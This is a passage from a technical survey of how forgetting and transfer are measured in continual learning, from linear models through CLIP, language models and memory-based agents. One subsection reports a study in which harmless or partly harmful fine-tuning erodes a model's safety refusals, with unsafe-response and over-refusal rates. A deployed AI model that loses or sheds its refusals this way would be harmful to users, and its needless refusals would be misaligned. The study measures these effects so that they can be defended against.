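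Li and colleagues base their conclusion that similar tasks cause more forgetting on the products between the tasks' vectors, which are large when tasks are similar. But the product of an earlier and a later task enters the formula with a negative sign, so similarity between them reduces forgetting. Similarity increases forgetting only between two earlier tasks or between two later ones. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues write that later tasks interfere more when misaligned with earlier ones, which fits the formula. They repeat the claim about similar tasks when describing experiments with small trained transformers. If those models did forget more after similar tasks, this theory doesn't explain it.

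The definition counts any change in the prediction as forgetting, so it can also make helpful tasks look harmful. Suppose tasks 2 and 3 are identical and their weights are at right angles to those of task 1. Task 3 moves the average toward the correct weights for task 2, so the squared error on task 2 falls from 0.50 to 0.22. Forgetting of task 2 is still 0.06, whereas a measure based on the rise in error would give −0.28.

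Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, on prompts that gave examples of sentiment classification and then of news classification. With one example of each, accuracy on sentiment fell from 93.4% to 47.2%. Guessing between two sentiments should score about 50%, so the model probably gave some answers that were not sentiments. The test used only one pair of tasks, so it provides no evidence about the effect of task similarity.

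### Which disagreements the definitions explain

| Study | Meaning of similarity | Error measured | Tasks scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Blend of images and labels | Accuracy | Task 1 | Most forgetting at intermediate similarity |
| Evron and colleagues | Angle between inputs, shared solution | Training loss | Average of both tasks | Peak at 45° after one pass, at smaller angles after repetition |
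| Asanuma and colleagues | Shared input components; similarity of rules | Fresh data | Task 1 during task 2 | Least forgetting with different inputs and similar rules |
| Hiratani | Correlation of inputs; correlation of readouts | Fresh data | Task 2 before training on it, task 1 after task 2 | Similar inputs with unrelated readouts are worst for both |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Fraction of input directions left unrotated | Training loss in theory, test error in networks | Task 1 in theory, all seen tasks in networks | Intermediate peak only in very large models |
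| Lee and colleagues | Similarity of the teachers' weights | Fresh data | Both tasks during task 2 | Intermediate peak in forgetting; similarity helps new learning early and harms it later |
| Shan and colleagues, one output layer | Shared relevant features; agreement of rules | Training data | Task 1 | Most forgetting with shared features and conflicting rules |
| Shan and colleagues, separate output layers | Overall task similarity | Retention and generalization | Old tasks and the newest | Dissimilar tasks can leave memory intact but ruin new learning |
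| Li and colleagues | Alignment of later tasks' correct weights with those of earlier tasks | Squared change in prediction | Each task at the end of the prompt | Stated to rise with similarity; the formula implies that it falls |

Lin and colleagues found that forgetting rises steadily with the distance between solutions, while Evron and colleagues found that it peaks at an intermediate angle between inputs. These results appear to conflict only because the two studies define similarity differently, and Hiratani's formula produces both. The difference in definition also explains why Goldfarb and colleagues found the most forgetting under full rotations in small models. The in-context result conflicts with the others mainly because the sign of a term was misread in that paper.

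Lee and colleagues found that forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity when only the correct solutions changed between tasks. The two-task linear models cannot produce this peak. Unlike those models, Lee and colleagues' student network learns its own features and has a separate head for each task, but it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the peak.

How long the peak lasts is also uncertain. In Hiratani's network it disappeared after long training, while Goldfarb and colleagues still saw a peak after 100 passes over each task's data. Both studies used shuffled digits and measured test error, but their targets and networks differed.

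The studies conflict most over new learning in networks with separate output layers. Lee and colleagues' students did best on the new task in the long run when it was nearly unrelated to the old one, but Shan and colleagues' networks failed to generalize under that condition. Lee and colleagues supplied a fresh example at every step, so their students couldn't overfit, whereas Shan and colleagues' networks fitted a limited set of examples exactly. This difference may explain the conflict, but neither study varied the amount of data and the similarity of the tasks in a way that would test the explanation in the other's network.

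## Measuring transfer to unseen tasks in trained networks

In the linear model, an exact formula gives the error on tasks the model has not yet learned. In trained networks, researchers have to measure what earlier tasks contribute to a new one. They use the term "forward transfer" for both the model's score on a task before any training on it and how quickly or how well the model then learns the task.

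### The score on the next task

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined forward transfer (FWT) in the first sense, as the score on each task just before training on it, minus the untrained model's score:

$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(a_{j-1,j}-a_{0,j}\right).$$

In the example matrix, the model scores 60, 65 and 58 on tasks 2, 3 and 4 just before training on them, and the untrained model scores 50 on each. The gains are 10, 15 and 8 points, so forward transfer is 11.

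This average uses only one of the scores above the diagonal in each column. The example has six scores on unseen tasks after training begins, and their mean is 56.7, which is 6.7 points above the untrained model. This gain is smaller because it includes scores on tasks more than one step ahead, such as task 4, on which the model still scores 50 after learning task 1. But three of the six scores are for task 4 and only one is for task 2, so the six-score average depends heavily on which tasks come last.

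The two averages can differ much more in real experiments. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato published full matrices for their 20 tasks of rotated digits. After the first task, the network trained with their GEM method recognized 64% of the digits in task 2 but only 10% in task 13, no better than guessing. On average over the whole run, its accuracy exceeded the untrained network's by 0.70 on the next task but by only 0.25 across all 190 scores on unseen tasks. Judging by the scores, the rotation angle probably changed steadily along the sequence, so the next task was always one of the most similar. If the tasks were in random order, the next task would be no more similar, on average, than the other unseen tasks.

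The paper reports 0.66 instead of 0.70, apparently because the calculation divided by all 20 tasks rather than the 19 in the formula.

### New classes without a trained output

On CIFAR-100 photographs, forward transfer in the same paper was close to zero. Each task had its own output layer, which still had random weights before training on that task. The network's predictions were therefore random, even if its internal features were useful. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected this because a task's number contains no information about what the task requires.

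Smith and colleagues point out that class-incremental learning has the same problem. Forward transfer can be slightly negative in this setting, because an untrained network sometimes predicts a new class correctly by chance, while a trained one may predict only the classes it has been trained on.

Smith and colleagues therefore test probes (new output layers trained on a frozen network's features) on the next task instead of an old one. They subtract the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network's features, so the result shows whether earlier training has made the features more useful for that task.

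Measured transfer depends heavily on the baseline, which is the accuracy of probes on untrained features. With pairs of handwritten digits, the baseline was 97.2%, so no method could gain more than 2.8 points, and the measured changes ranged from −5.7 to +1.5 points. With pictures of clothing, the baseline was 84.5% and every method gained between 11.1 and 12.8 points. On Split CIFAR-100, the baseline was only 18.5% and the gains ranged from 34.2 to 52.3 points. Smith and colleagues conclude that transfer depended more on the benchmark than on the training method.

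However, the gains on CIFAR-100 may not all come from the task sequence. The comparison methods used convolutional layers that the researchers had pretrained on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, and frozen. If the baseline network lacked these layers, as its description suggests, some of the gain comes from pretraining on CIFAR-10. Probing the network just before task 1, with the pretrained layers in place, would separate the two contributions.

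### Learning faster or better than from scratch

Forward transfer in the second sense requires a reference model that learns the new task alone. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, used this approach for a simulated robot arm that learns tasks such as closing a faucet and pushing an object. They compare success rates over the whole of training:

$$\text{FT}_i=\frac{\text{AUC}_i-\text{AUC}_i^{b}}{1-\text{AUC}_i^{b}}.$$

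Here $\text{AUC}_i$ is the area under the learning curve for task i, scaled so that it equals the average success rate during training. $\text{AUC}_i^{b}$ is the same quantity for a model that learns the task from scratch. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, forward transfer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The maximum is 1, but there is no minimum. If a model trained from scratch averages 0.8 and the sequential model averages 0.2, the result is −3. A few tasks that are easy to learn from scratch can therefore dominate the mean.

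Another option compares only the scores at the end of training on each task. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) subtracts an independent model's accuracy on a task from the sequential model's accuracy right after learning it. On its CIFAR benchmark, the paper's own method gained 6.1 points and EWC gained 0.17. This measure resembles intransigence with the sign reversed, but intransigence uses a model trained jointly on all tasks so far as its reference.

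For the linear model, Lin and colleagues take the sequential model's expected error on a task just after learning it, subtract the expected error of a model that learned the same task from scratch, and call the difference forward transfer. They state that a positive value means earlier learning helped. But both terms are errors, so the difference is negative when earlier learning helps. In the earlier example with r = 0.5 and similar solutions (ρ = 0.8), the error on task 2 just after learning it is 0.35. A model that starts with all its weights at zero reaches only 0.50. The difference is −0.15, although learning task 1 was beneficial. With ρ = 0.2, it is +0.15, and learning task 1 was harmful.

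Lin and colleagues also use the formula to argue that recent tasks influence a new one most. They modified TRGP, a method that reuses knowledge from the most closely related old tasks, to give more weight to recent ones. On Split CIFAR-100, final accuracy rose from 74.46% to 75.31% and backward transfer from −0.9 to 0.13. Neither measure isolates forward transfer, so these results don't show whether the change worked for the reason they give.

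### When the two meanings disagree

In the linear model, the two meanings of transfer always agree on whether earlier tasks helped, if the model trained from scratch starts with the untrained model's weights. Training on a task multiplies the expected error on it by r and adds a noise term that doesn't depend on the starting weights. Training therefore shrinks any advantage from earlier tasks but can't change its sign. For example, when r is 0.5, an advantage of 0.30 before training becomes 0.15 afterward.

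Deep networks have no such guarantee. In the example matrix, the model scores 92, 90 and 94 on tasks 2, 3 and 4 right after learning them. If separate models trained from scratch score 95, 93 and 96, the sequential model is 2.7 points worse on average, even though its forward transfer before training is +11. A network might also start a task with a random output layer, and so show no transfer before training, but learn the task faster because its features are already useful.

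*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a language model with 3 billion parameters. With EWC, the score before training was 0.06 points below the original model's, but the score after training was 1.97 points above that of a model trained on the task alone. The two measures also differed in sign for several other methods. Each task had only 200 test examples, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

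Papers also differ in what they call forward transfer. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two measures, the area between learning curves and the change in an agent's reward after training on another task. *RIFAR* (2026), a study of robot learning, describes forward transfer as a model's ability to learn new tasks after it has been updated.

The distinction between forward and backward transfer also becomes unclear when a sequence of tasks repeats, because the first task then comes both before and after the second. Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, therefore use a single measure of transfer for every pair of tasks: the change in reward on one task while the agent trains on another, divided by the best reward on the task being measured. In the example matrix, training on task 2 gives −10/93 = −0.11 for task 1 and +10/90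 = +0.11 for task 3. They also record the lowest reward during training to detect temporary losses.

### Image-text models

Some models can do many tasks without being trained on them, which researchers call zero-shot ability. A common example is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. To classify an image, the tester writes a sentence for each possible class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the sentence whose numbers are most similar to the image's. Adding a class requires only a new sentence, so there is no new output layer to train.

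With such a model, the main risk is losing transfer that already exists. *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called MTIL to measure this loss. The model learns 11 image datasets one after another, including aircraft, pets, food and handwritten digits. During testing, the model is told which dataset each image comes from, so it chooses only among that dataset's classes.

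Three scores summarize the matrix. For Transfer, each task's accuracy is averaged over the stages before the model trains on it, and these values are then averaged over every task except the first. Average is the mean accuracy over all tasks and training stages, and Last is the mean accuracy over all tasks after the final stage. In the example matrix, the Transfer values for tasks 2, 3 and 4 are 60, 60 and 53.3, so Transfer is 57.8. This is higher than 56.7, the simple mean of the six accuracies behind those values, because Transfer weights each task equally. Average is 73.9 and Last is 80.

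Transfer does not subtract the original model's score, so it has to be compared with that score. The original model's score depends on the order of the datasets. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) gives 69.4 for unmodified CLIP in one standard order (Order I) and 65.4 in the other (Order II). The scores differ because Transfer leaves out the first dataset, which is aircraft in Order I (CLIP accuracy 24.3%) and cars in Order II (64.7%).

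Plain training in Order I lowered Transfer from 69.4 to 44.6, a loss of almost 25 points on tasks the model had not yet reached. Last rose from the original model's 65.3 to 77.3, so someone who looked only at the final scores would see an improvement and miss this loss. Average fell to 55.9, which did indicate a problem.

Zheng and colleagues' method, ZSCL, reduced the drop in Transfer to 1.3 points. It penalizes differences between how the model and the original CLIP match a varied set of reference images and texts. The images need no labels, and the texts do not have to describe them. ZSCL also averages the model's weights during training.

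### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have brought Transfer back to about the level of unmodified CLIP, but not far above it. The next table shows Transfer in Order II and its values for three of the datasets. The results for the trained models come from *Enhancing Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Prefix Weighting* (2026), whose own method is in the last row. The scores for unmodified CLIP come from *DIMoE-Adapters* (2026).

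| Model | Transfer | Handwritten digits | Caltech101 (objects) | EuroSAT (satellite images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 65.4 | 59.4 | 88.4 | 54.9 |
| ZSCL | 64.2 | 57.5 | 88.2 | 55.2 |
| MoE-Adapters | 64.3 | 59.5 | 86.9 | 54.6 |
| DIKI | 64.4 | 59.8 | 93.3 | 46.8 |
| GIFT | 65.9 | 63.4 | 90.4 | 51.8 |
| Dynamic prefix weighting | 65.7 | 63.3 | 94.0 | 49.4 |

The average can stay close to the original model's even when accuracy on individual datasets changes by several points. With dynamic prefix weighting, accuracy on Caltech101 before training on it was 5.6 points higher than the original model's, while accuracy on satellite images before training on them was 5.5 points lower. Some of these differences may arise because the two papers worded the class descriptions differently, if they did.

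The results are similar with only five training images per class. In Order I, the method in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) had a Transfer of 68.1, also 1.3 points below unmodified CLIP. Its Average was 70.3 and its Last was 75.4.

Averaging over stages can also hide a temporary loss. If accuracy on an unseen task starts at 60, falls to 50 and then rises to 70, the average of the last two scores is 60, the same as the starting accuracy. *TASSO* (2026) instead reports zero-shot degradation, the largest drop below the original model's accuracy, averaged over unseen tasks. Here it would be 10 points, even if the final score were 90, because gains don't count.

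Transfer covers only datasets the model will eventually learn. *STABLE* (2026) also tests CLIP on images of food and pets, which are not in its ten-task training sequence. With the Adam optimizer, accuracy on both fell progressively as the model learned the ten tasks. So did the margin, which is the image's similarity to the correct description minus its similarity to the closest wrong one. The margin can reveal a decline before accuracy does, because accuracy falls only when a wrong description becomes more similar to the image than the correct one.

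### Whether less forgetting brings more transfer

Protecting old tasks could help a model learn new ones by preserving useful knowledge, or hinder it by restricting what the model can change. Wołczyk and colleagues found more evidence of restriction in their robot experiments. The table shows results after the model went through ten tasks twice, with a new output layer each time.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
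|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM (stored examples as constraints) | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| L2 (equal penalty on all weight changes) | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Storing all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

The two methods with severe forgetting had positive forward transfer, but among the methods with little forgetting, only PackNet did. PackNet reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes that part, so new tasks can use the old features without changing them.

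Even PackNet's forward transfer of 0.19 was far below the 0.46 that seemed possible. Wołczyk and colleagues calculated the higher figure by training models on pairs of tasks to measure how much each task helped with each other task, then averaging the transfer from the most helpful earlier task. Forward transfer also declined on the second pass through the same ten tasks, from 0.32 to 0.08 with plain training and from 0.21 to 0.17 with PackNet. Part of the problem may be that the agent discarded its stored experience and began by acting randomly each time the task changed.

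However, forgetting can reduce transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues built sequences of three tasks in which the first task helped with the third and the second helped less or interfered with it. Learning the second task reduced the benefit of the first, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

In image classifiers, less forgetting sometimes accompanies higher forward transfer, but not always. On rotated digits, GEM had almost no forgetting and the highest forward transfer. But EWC forgot more than plain training, with a backward transfer of −0.20 against −0.09, and had higher forward transfer, at 0.58 against 0.45. Forward transfer is higher when a network performs well on similar tasks, and EWC had initially learned each task better.

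In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the relationship between forgetting and probe results depended on the dataset. On the clothing dataset, forgetting ranged from zero to 79 points, but the probe results were almost the same. On CIFAR-100, the five methods with networks of about 11 million parameters ranked the same on both measures. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which tries to preserve the network's earlier responses, ranked first, with 4.6 points of forgetting and a probe gain of 49.3. Plain training had 81.5 points of forgetting and a probe gain of 35.0. LwF's final accuracy was only 10.8%, which greatly understated how useful its features were for new tasks.

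In image-text models, the data used to limit forgetting can affect learned tasks and zero-shot ability differently. Zheng and colleagues varied the texts used in ZSCL's penalty, without averaging the weights. Texts from earlier tasks gave a Last of 83.7 and a Transfer of 54.0, while the names of 1,000 general image classes gave 83.0 and 56.8. Using 13,000 sentences from a collection of image captions gave higher scores on both, 84.0 and 58.9, and 1,000 random sentences did nearly as well.

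## Language models and agents, where the list of seen tasks is unclear

Measuring error on seen tasks requires a list of the tasks a model has already learned, and nobody has such a list for a large language model. The model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large amount of text, mostly from the web. That text contains translations, proofs, computer code and answers to quiz questions, but it isn't divided into tasks. Developers then train the model further and test it on benchmarks. If a score falls, the model may have forgotten something it learned in pretraining, or it may have become worse at generalizing to something it never trained on.

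The score alone can't separate the two. If pretraining covered a share s of a benchmark's questions, then

$$\text{total drop}=s\times\text{drop on covered questions}+(1-s)\times\text{drop on new questions}.$$

This is the earlier identity for all-task error, with τ/T replaced by an unknown s. If pretraining covered half the tasks, a 6-point fall in the average could mean a 12-point loss on that half and no loss on the rest, or a 6-point loss on both halves.

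Papers often describe the same tasks both as out-of-distribution and as a test of forgetting. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes five benchmarks as "out-of-distribution" and also uses them to test for catastrophic forgetting. After full fine-tuning on clinical guidelines, the average score on them fell by 1.9 points with training text from one generator and by 4.7 with text from four. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it fell by 6.0 and 7.7 points, respectively. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the drop on an "out-of-domain" task after a few training steps as an early sign of forgetting.

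Researchers who pretrain a model themselves know what text it saw. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) measures forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pages from the pretraining collection. In small models, fine-tuning with optimizers based on Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as fine-tuning with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Forgetting was usually greatest after training on code or mathematics and least after music. The held-out loss is a seen-task error on fresh data, with each kind of text weighted by how common it is. An ability that matters for only a tiny part of the text could therefore disappear with almost no effect on the average.

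### Web text in order of date

Dates are one way to divide web text into tasks. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) used 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. Its main models, with 3 billion weights, trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on the later months in order, with tokens split equally among them. The paper tested models from different stages of training on held-out pages from past, current and future months, which gives a score matrix with months as tasks.

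Some months are harder to predict than others, so they subtract the score of a reference model that trained on all the months together:

$$R_{i,j}=E_{i,j}-E_j^*.$$

$E_{i,j}$ is the logarithm of perplexity on month j after training on month i, and $E_j^*$ is the reference model's score on month j. Lower values in the table are better, and a negative value means the sequential model beat the reference. The table shows averages for runs with 440 billion tokens in total, or 1.16 trillion in the last row.

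| Training method | Past months | Month just learned | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half new data, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new data alone gave the best results on current and future months and the worst on past months, where perplexity was about 8.5% higher than the reference model's. Replaying old data for half of each month's training nearly eliminated that gap and made results on future months only slightly worse.

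Seen-task error covers the first two columns, and all-task error covers all three. The diagonal is less than 1% of a 114-by-114 matrix, so the average over the whole matrix is close to the mean of the past and future columns, about 0.11 for new data only and 0.08 for half replay. The method that forgets most would score best on future months alone, but replay would score better on either seen-task or all-task error.

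Li and colleagues call the average error on past months "backward transfer", but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use that name for a change in performance. Subtracting the second column from the first gives only a rough estimate of forgetting, because the two columns weight the months differently. The first month counts as a past month after every later stage, and the last month never does.

Dates also don't fully separate seen from unseen text. The researchers removed near-duplicate pages within each month but, by default, not between months, so a model may already have trained on a page that appears in a future month's test set. Later pages can also repeat earlier facts. In a separate test on Wikipedia, models often did best on a month's articles years after training on that month's web pages, even without replay.

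Whether forgetting old web pages matters depends on the subject. Training on equal amounts of data from every month, with a gradually falling learning rate, reduced error on mathematics questions from past months from 0.048 to −0.028 relative to the reference. The same change raised error on documentation for older versions of PyTorch, a programming library, from −0.020 to 0.141. PyTorch dates from 2016, so replaying pages from before then takes training time away from more useful text.

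### Questions lost and questions gained

For models whose pretraining data is unknown, it is possible to treat a question as learned if the model answered it correctly before further training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare each answer before and after. They define forgetting, F, as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, BT, as the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is

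$$\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}=BT-F.$$

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after training. They could be the same 700 questions, or the model could have lost 150 correct answers and gained 150 others. In the second case, F and BT would both be 15% while accuracy stayed at 70%. The researchers argue that such gains and losses shouldn't cancel out, because knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

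Most of their questions are multiple-choice, so some of these changes come from guessing. With k choices and accuracy a, they assume that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. The share of lucky guesses is then (1 − a)/(k − 1). They estimate the forgetting due to chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\left(1-a_{\text{after}}\right)$$

and subtract it from F, with zero as the minimum. In the example with four choices, the model knows 600 answers and guesses 100 more correctly. Chance forgetting is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so corrected forgetting is 12%. The most it could be is 60%, the share of answers the model knew to begin with. The paper also gives an example in which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with four choices, and puts the corrected forgetting at about 6%, but its formula gives 8%.

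This correction is usually too small. For example, a model might know the answers to the same 600 of 1,000 questions in both tests and guess the other 400 anew each time. It guesses 100 correctly in the first test and gets 75 of those wrong in the second. The formula removes only 30 of the 75, leaving 4.5% forgetting even though the model has forgotten nothing. It removes too few because it uses the 30% error rate over all questions instead of the 75% error rate on the guessed ones.

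The models also generated text partly at random, so even an unchanged model would not give the same answers twice. Testing the original model twice would show how many answers to expect to change without any training.

Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks to compare nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Additional pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, also caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it improved mathematics. Training base models (pretraining only) to reason step by step brought large gains in mathematics and logic.

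The researchers count these gains as backward transfer, but a better score in mathematics after training on mathematics mainly reflects new learning and would belong on the diagonal of a score matrix.

Some losses were failures to follow instructions. A model specialized in code might add computer code to its answer when asked who was president of the United States, which made the answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few examples of the required format reduced the problem. Right-to-wrong counts therefore measure how many questions the model used to get right and now gets wrong, whether it had learned the answers or worked them out, but they don't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

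### Benchmarks outside the new task

Another common design is to train a model on one new task and then test it on unrelated benchmarks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used it to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then measured the drop on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming.

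The amount of forgetting depends on how far training goes, so the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-task and old-benchmark scores that RL and SFT achieved. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the old benchmarks.

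To find out what predicted these losses, the researchers built a smaller experiment in which they knew what the network had seen. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing together, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Naming any even digit counted as correct for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd image, so many different ways of answering could get a perfect score. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing pictures.

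The best predictor was how much the network's answers had changed on the new task, measured by KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\right].$$

$\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities the network gave to each possible answer before and after fine-tuning. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for changes in the weights or internal activations. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates. The tests also differed, because the clothing pictures were certainly a seen task, while the six benchmarks were an unknown mixture of seen and unseen material.

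This result suggests why RL causes less forgetting. RL raises the probability of correct answers that the model already sometimes gives, so its behavior doesn't need to change much, while SFT can push it toward answers it would rarely have given. In the digit experiment, SFT on the correct labels calculated to require the least change in behavior caused even less forgetting than RL. The choice of training answers therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the choice between SFT and RL.

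Later tests of the KL result have had mixed outcomes. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation was calculated from only six results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits that a 3-billion-parameter model uses to produce its answers, and found that RL left more of them intact than SFT did but learned the new task more slowly.

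The fixed-feature model of Ramasesh and colleagues suggests why the relationship between KL divergence on the new task and forgetting might not always hold. The divergence reflects the size of the corrections made for new examples but not how much the new and old features overlap, so the same amount of change could damage one old ability and leave another untouched.

### Forgetting on recent tasks

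In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that some evidence for RL's advantage comes from old benchmarks that models may already have seen in pretraining. They trained a vision-language model on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. All five datasets came out between May and October 2025, so the model was less likely to have seen them before.

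The table gives accuracy in percent for the model with 4 billion weights. GRPO and GSPO are standard forms of RL, and CPO is the researchers' own method. Backward transfer can be calculated from the first two columns with the earlier identity that links it to learning accuracy and the final average. The last column is the average over 11 benchmarks outside the sequence.

| Training method | Just after learning | Final average | Backward transfer | Other benchmarks |
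|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 | 64.3 |

Standard RL caused forgetting, but less than SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same ordering.

The two sets of tests rank GRPO and GSPO differently. GSPO had the higher final average on the five learned tasks because it learned them much better, but it lost more on the other benchmarks. The final average covers a known list of seen tasks, while the other benchmarks sample the rest of the model's abilities. CPO's overall score on those benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3, even though its score on one of them, which asks questions about real-world photographs, fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

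Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence should be measured on the old tasks, where it limits the possible loss:

$$|\text{old reward}-\text{new reward}|\le B\sqrt{\frac H2\,\bar D}.$$

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. The limit is strict in theory but hard to use. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers can have 200 tokens, the average divergence per token must be no more than 0.0001 to guarantee a loss of at most 10 points.

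Measuring this divergence also requires old data, so CPO approximates it by discouraging changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. EWC has a similar purpose, but CPO needs no separate calculation of each weight's importance.

Some RL methods add a penalty for KL divergence on the new task. Luo and colleagues report that this penalty made learning worse without consistently improving final accuracy across model sizes. In the model above, however, adding it to GRPO raised the final average from 48.5 to 52.2 and improved backward transfer from −13.6 to −8.2. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without such a penalty and used KL divergence only as a measurement, although Luo and colleagues suggest that Shenfeld's group credited the penalty with reducing forgetting.

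A third option is to measure divergence on a fixed reference set. Paula and colleagues did this by tracking changes in next-token probabilities. The arithmetic task consistently caused the largest change, and Google's Gemma was the most sensitive of the three models. Such a change doesn't by itself show whether the answers became worse.

### Safety as the first task

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a sequence of two tasks. The models first learned from 10,000 examples of safe responses, half to harmful requests and half to harmless ones that looked suspicious. They then learned mathematics, sentiment classification or programming. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion weights gave unsafe responses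 to harmful requests after the second task.

| Fine-tuning method | After mathematics (%) | After sentiment (%) | After programming (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |

DER (dark experience replay) stores some safety examples together with the model's original outputs and penalizes changes to those outputs. For mathematics, 250 stored examples were enough to prevent almost all unsafe responses, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

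Because the researchers did the safety training themselves, safety is definitely a seen task. The unsafe response rate is the final error on that task, not the increase in error since the safety training. The test requests came from different collections than the training examples, so the rate also reflects how well the refusals generalize.

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on this test, so the researchers also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that looked suspicious. When a tenth of the mathematics training data consisted of harmful examples, DER kept unsafe responses down to 2.3% but refused 14.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning.

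Harmful examples in the second task's data also change what the result means, because they teach the opposite of the first task. When a tenth of the data was harmful, a model trained with LwF gave unsafe responses to 2.7% of harmful requests, compared with 55.6% when a fifth was harmful. The model may have forgotten its safety training, or it may just have learned the new behavior it was trained on.

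### Agents with stored memories

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often using software tools. Some agents learn without changing their weights, by saving notes, past conversations or reusable instructions and consulting them in later tasks. Clearing this memory restores the original agent exactly, so researchers can run the same agent with and without its experience.

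Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, build their main measure on this comparison. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and its reward is the share it doesn't use. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer searches as it goes on. The gain on question t is

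$$g_t=r_t^{\text{with memory}}-r_t^{\text{without memory}}.$$

Both runs use the same question, so its difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. To combine domains with different rewards, the researchers divide the average gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{\bar r^{\text{with}}-\bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{without}}}.$$

This normalized gain has the same form as Wołczyk and colleagues' forward transfer for robots, but the baseline is the memoryless agent instead of a model trained from scratch. If the maximum reward is 1, an agent that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 and one that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 both have a normalized gain of 25%. The researchers therefore also report reward on a common scale, where 0% is GPT-5.4's reward without memory and 100% is the maximum.

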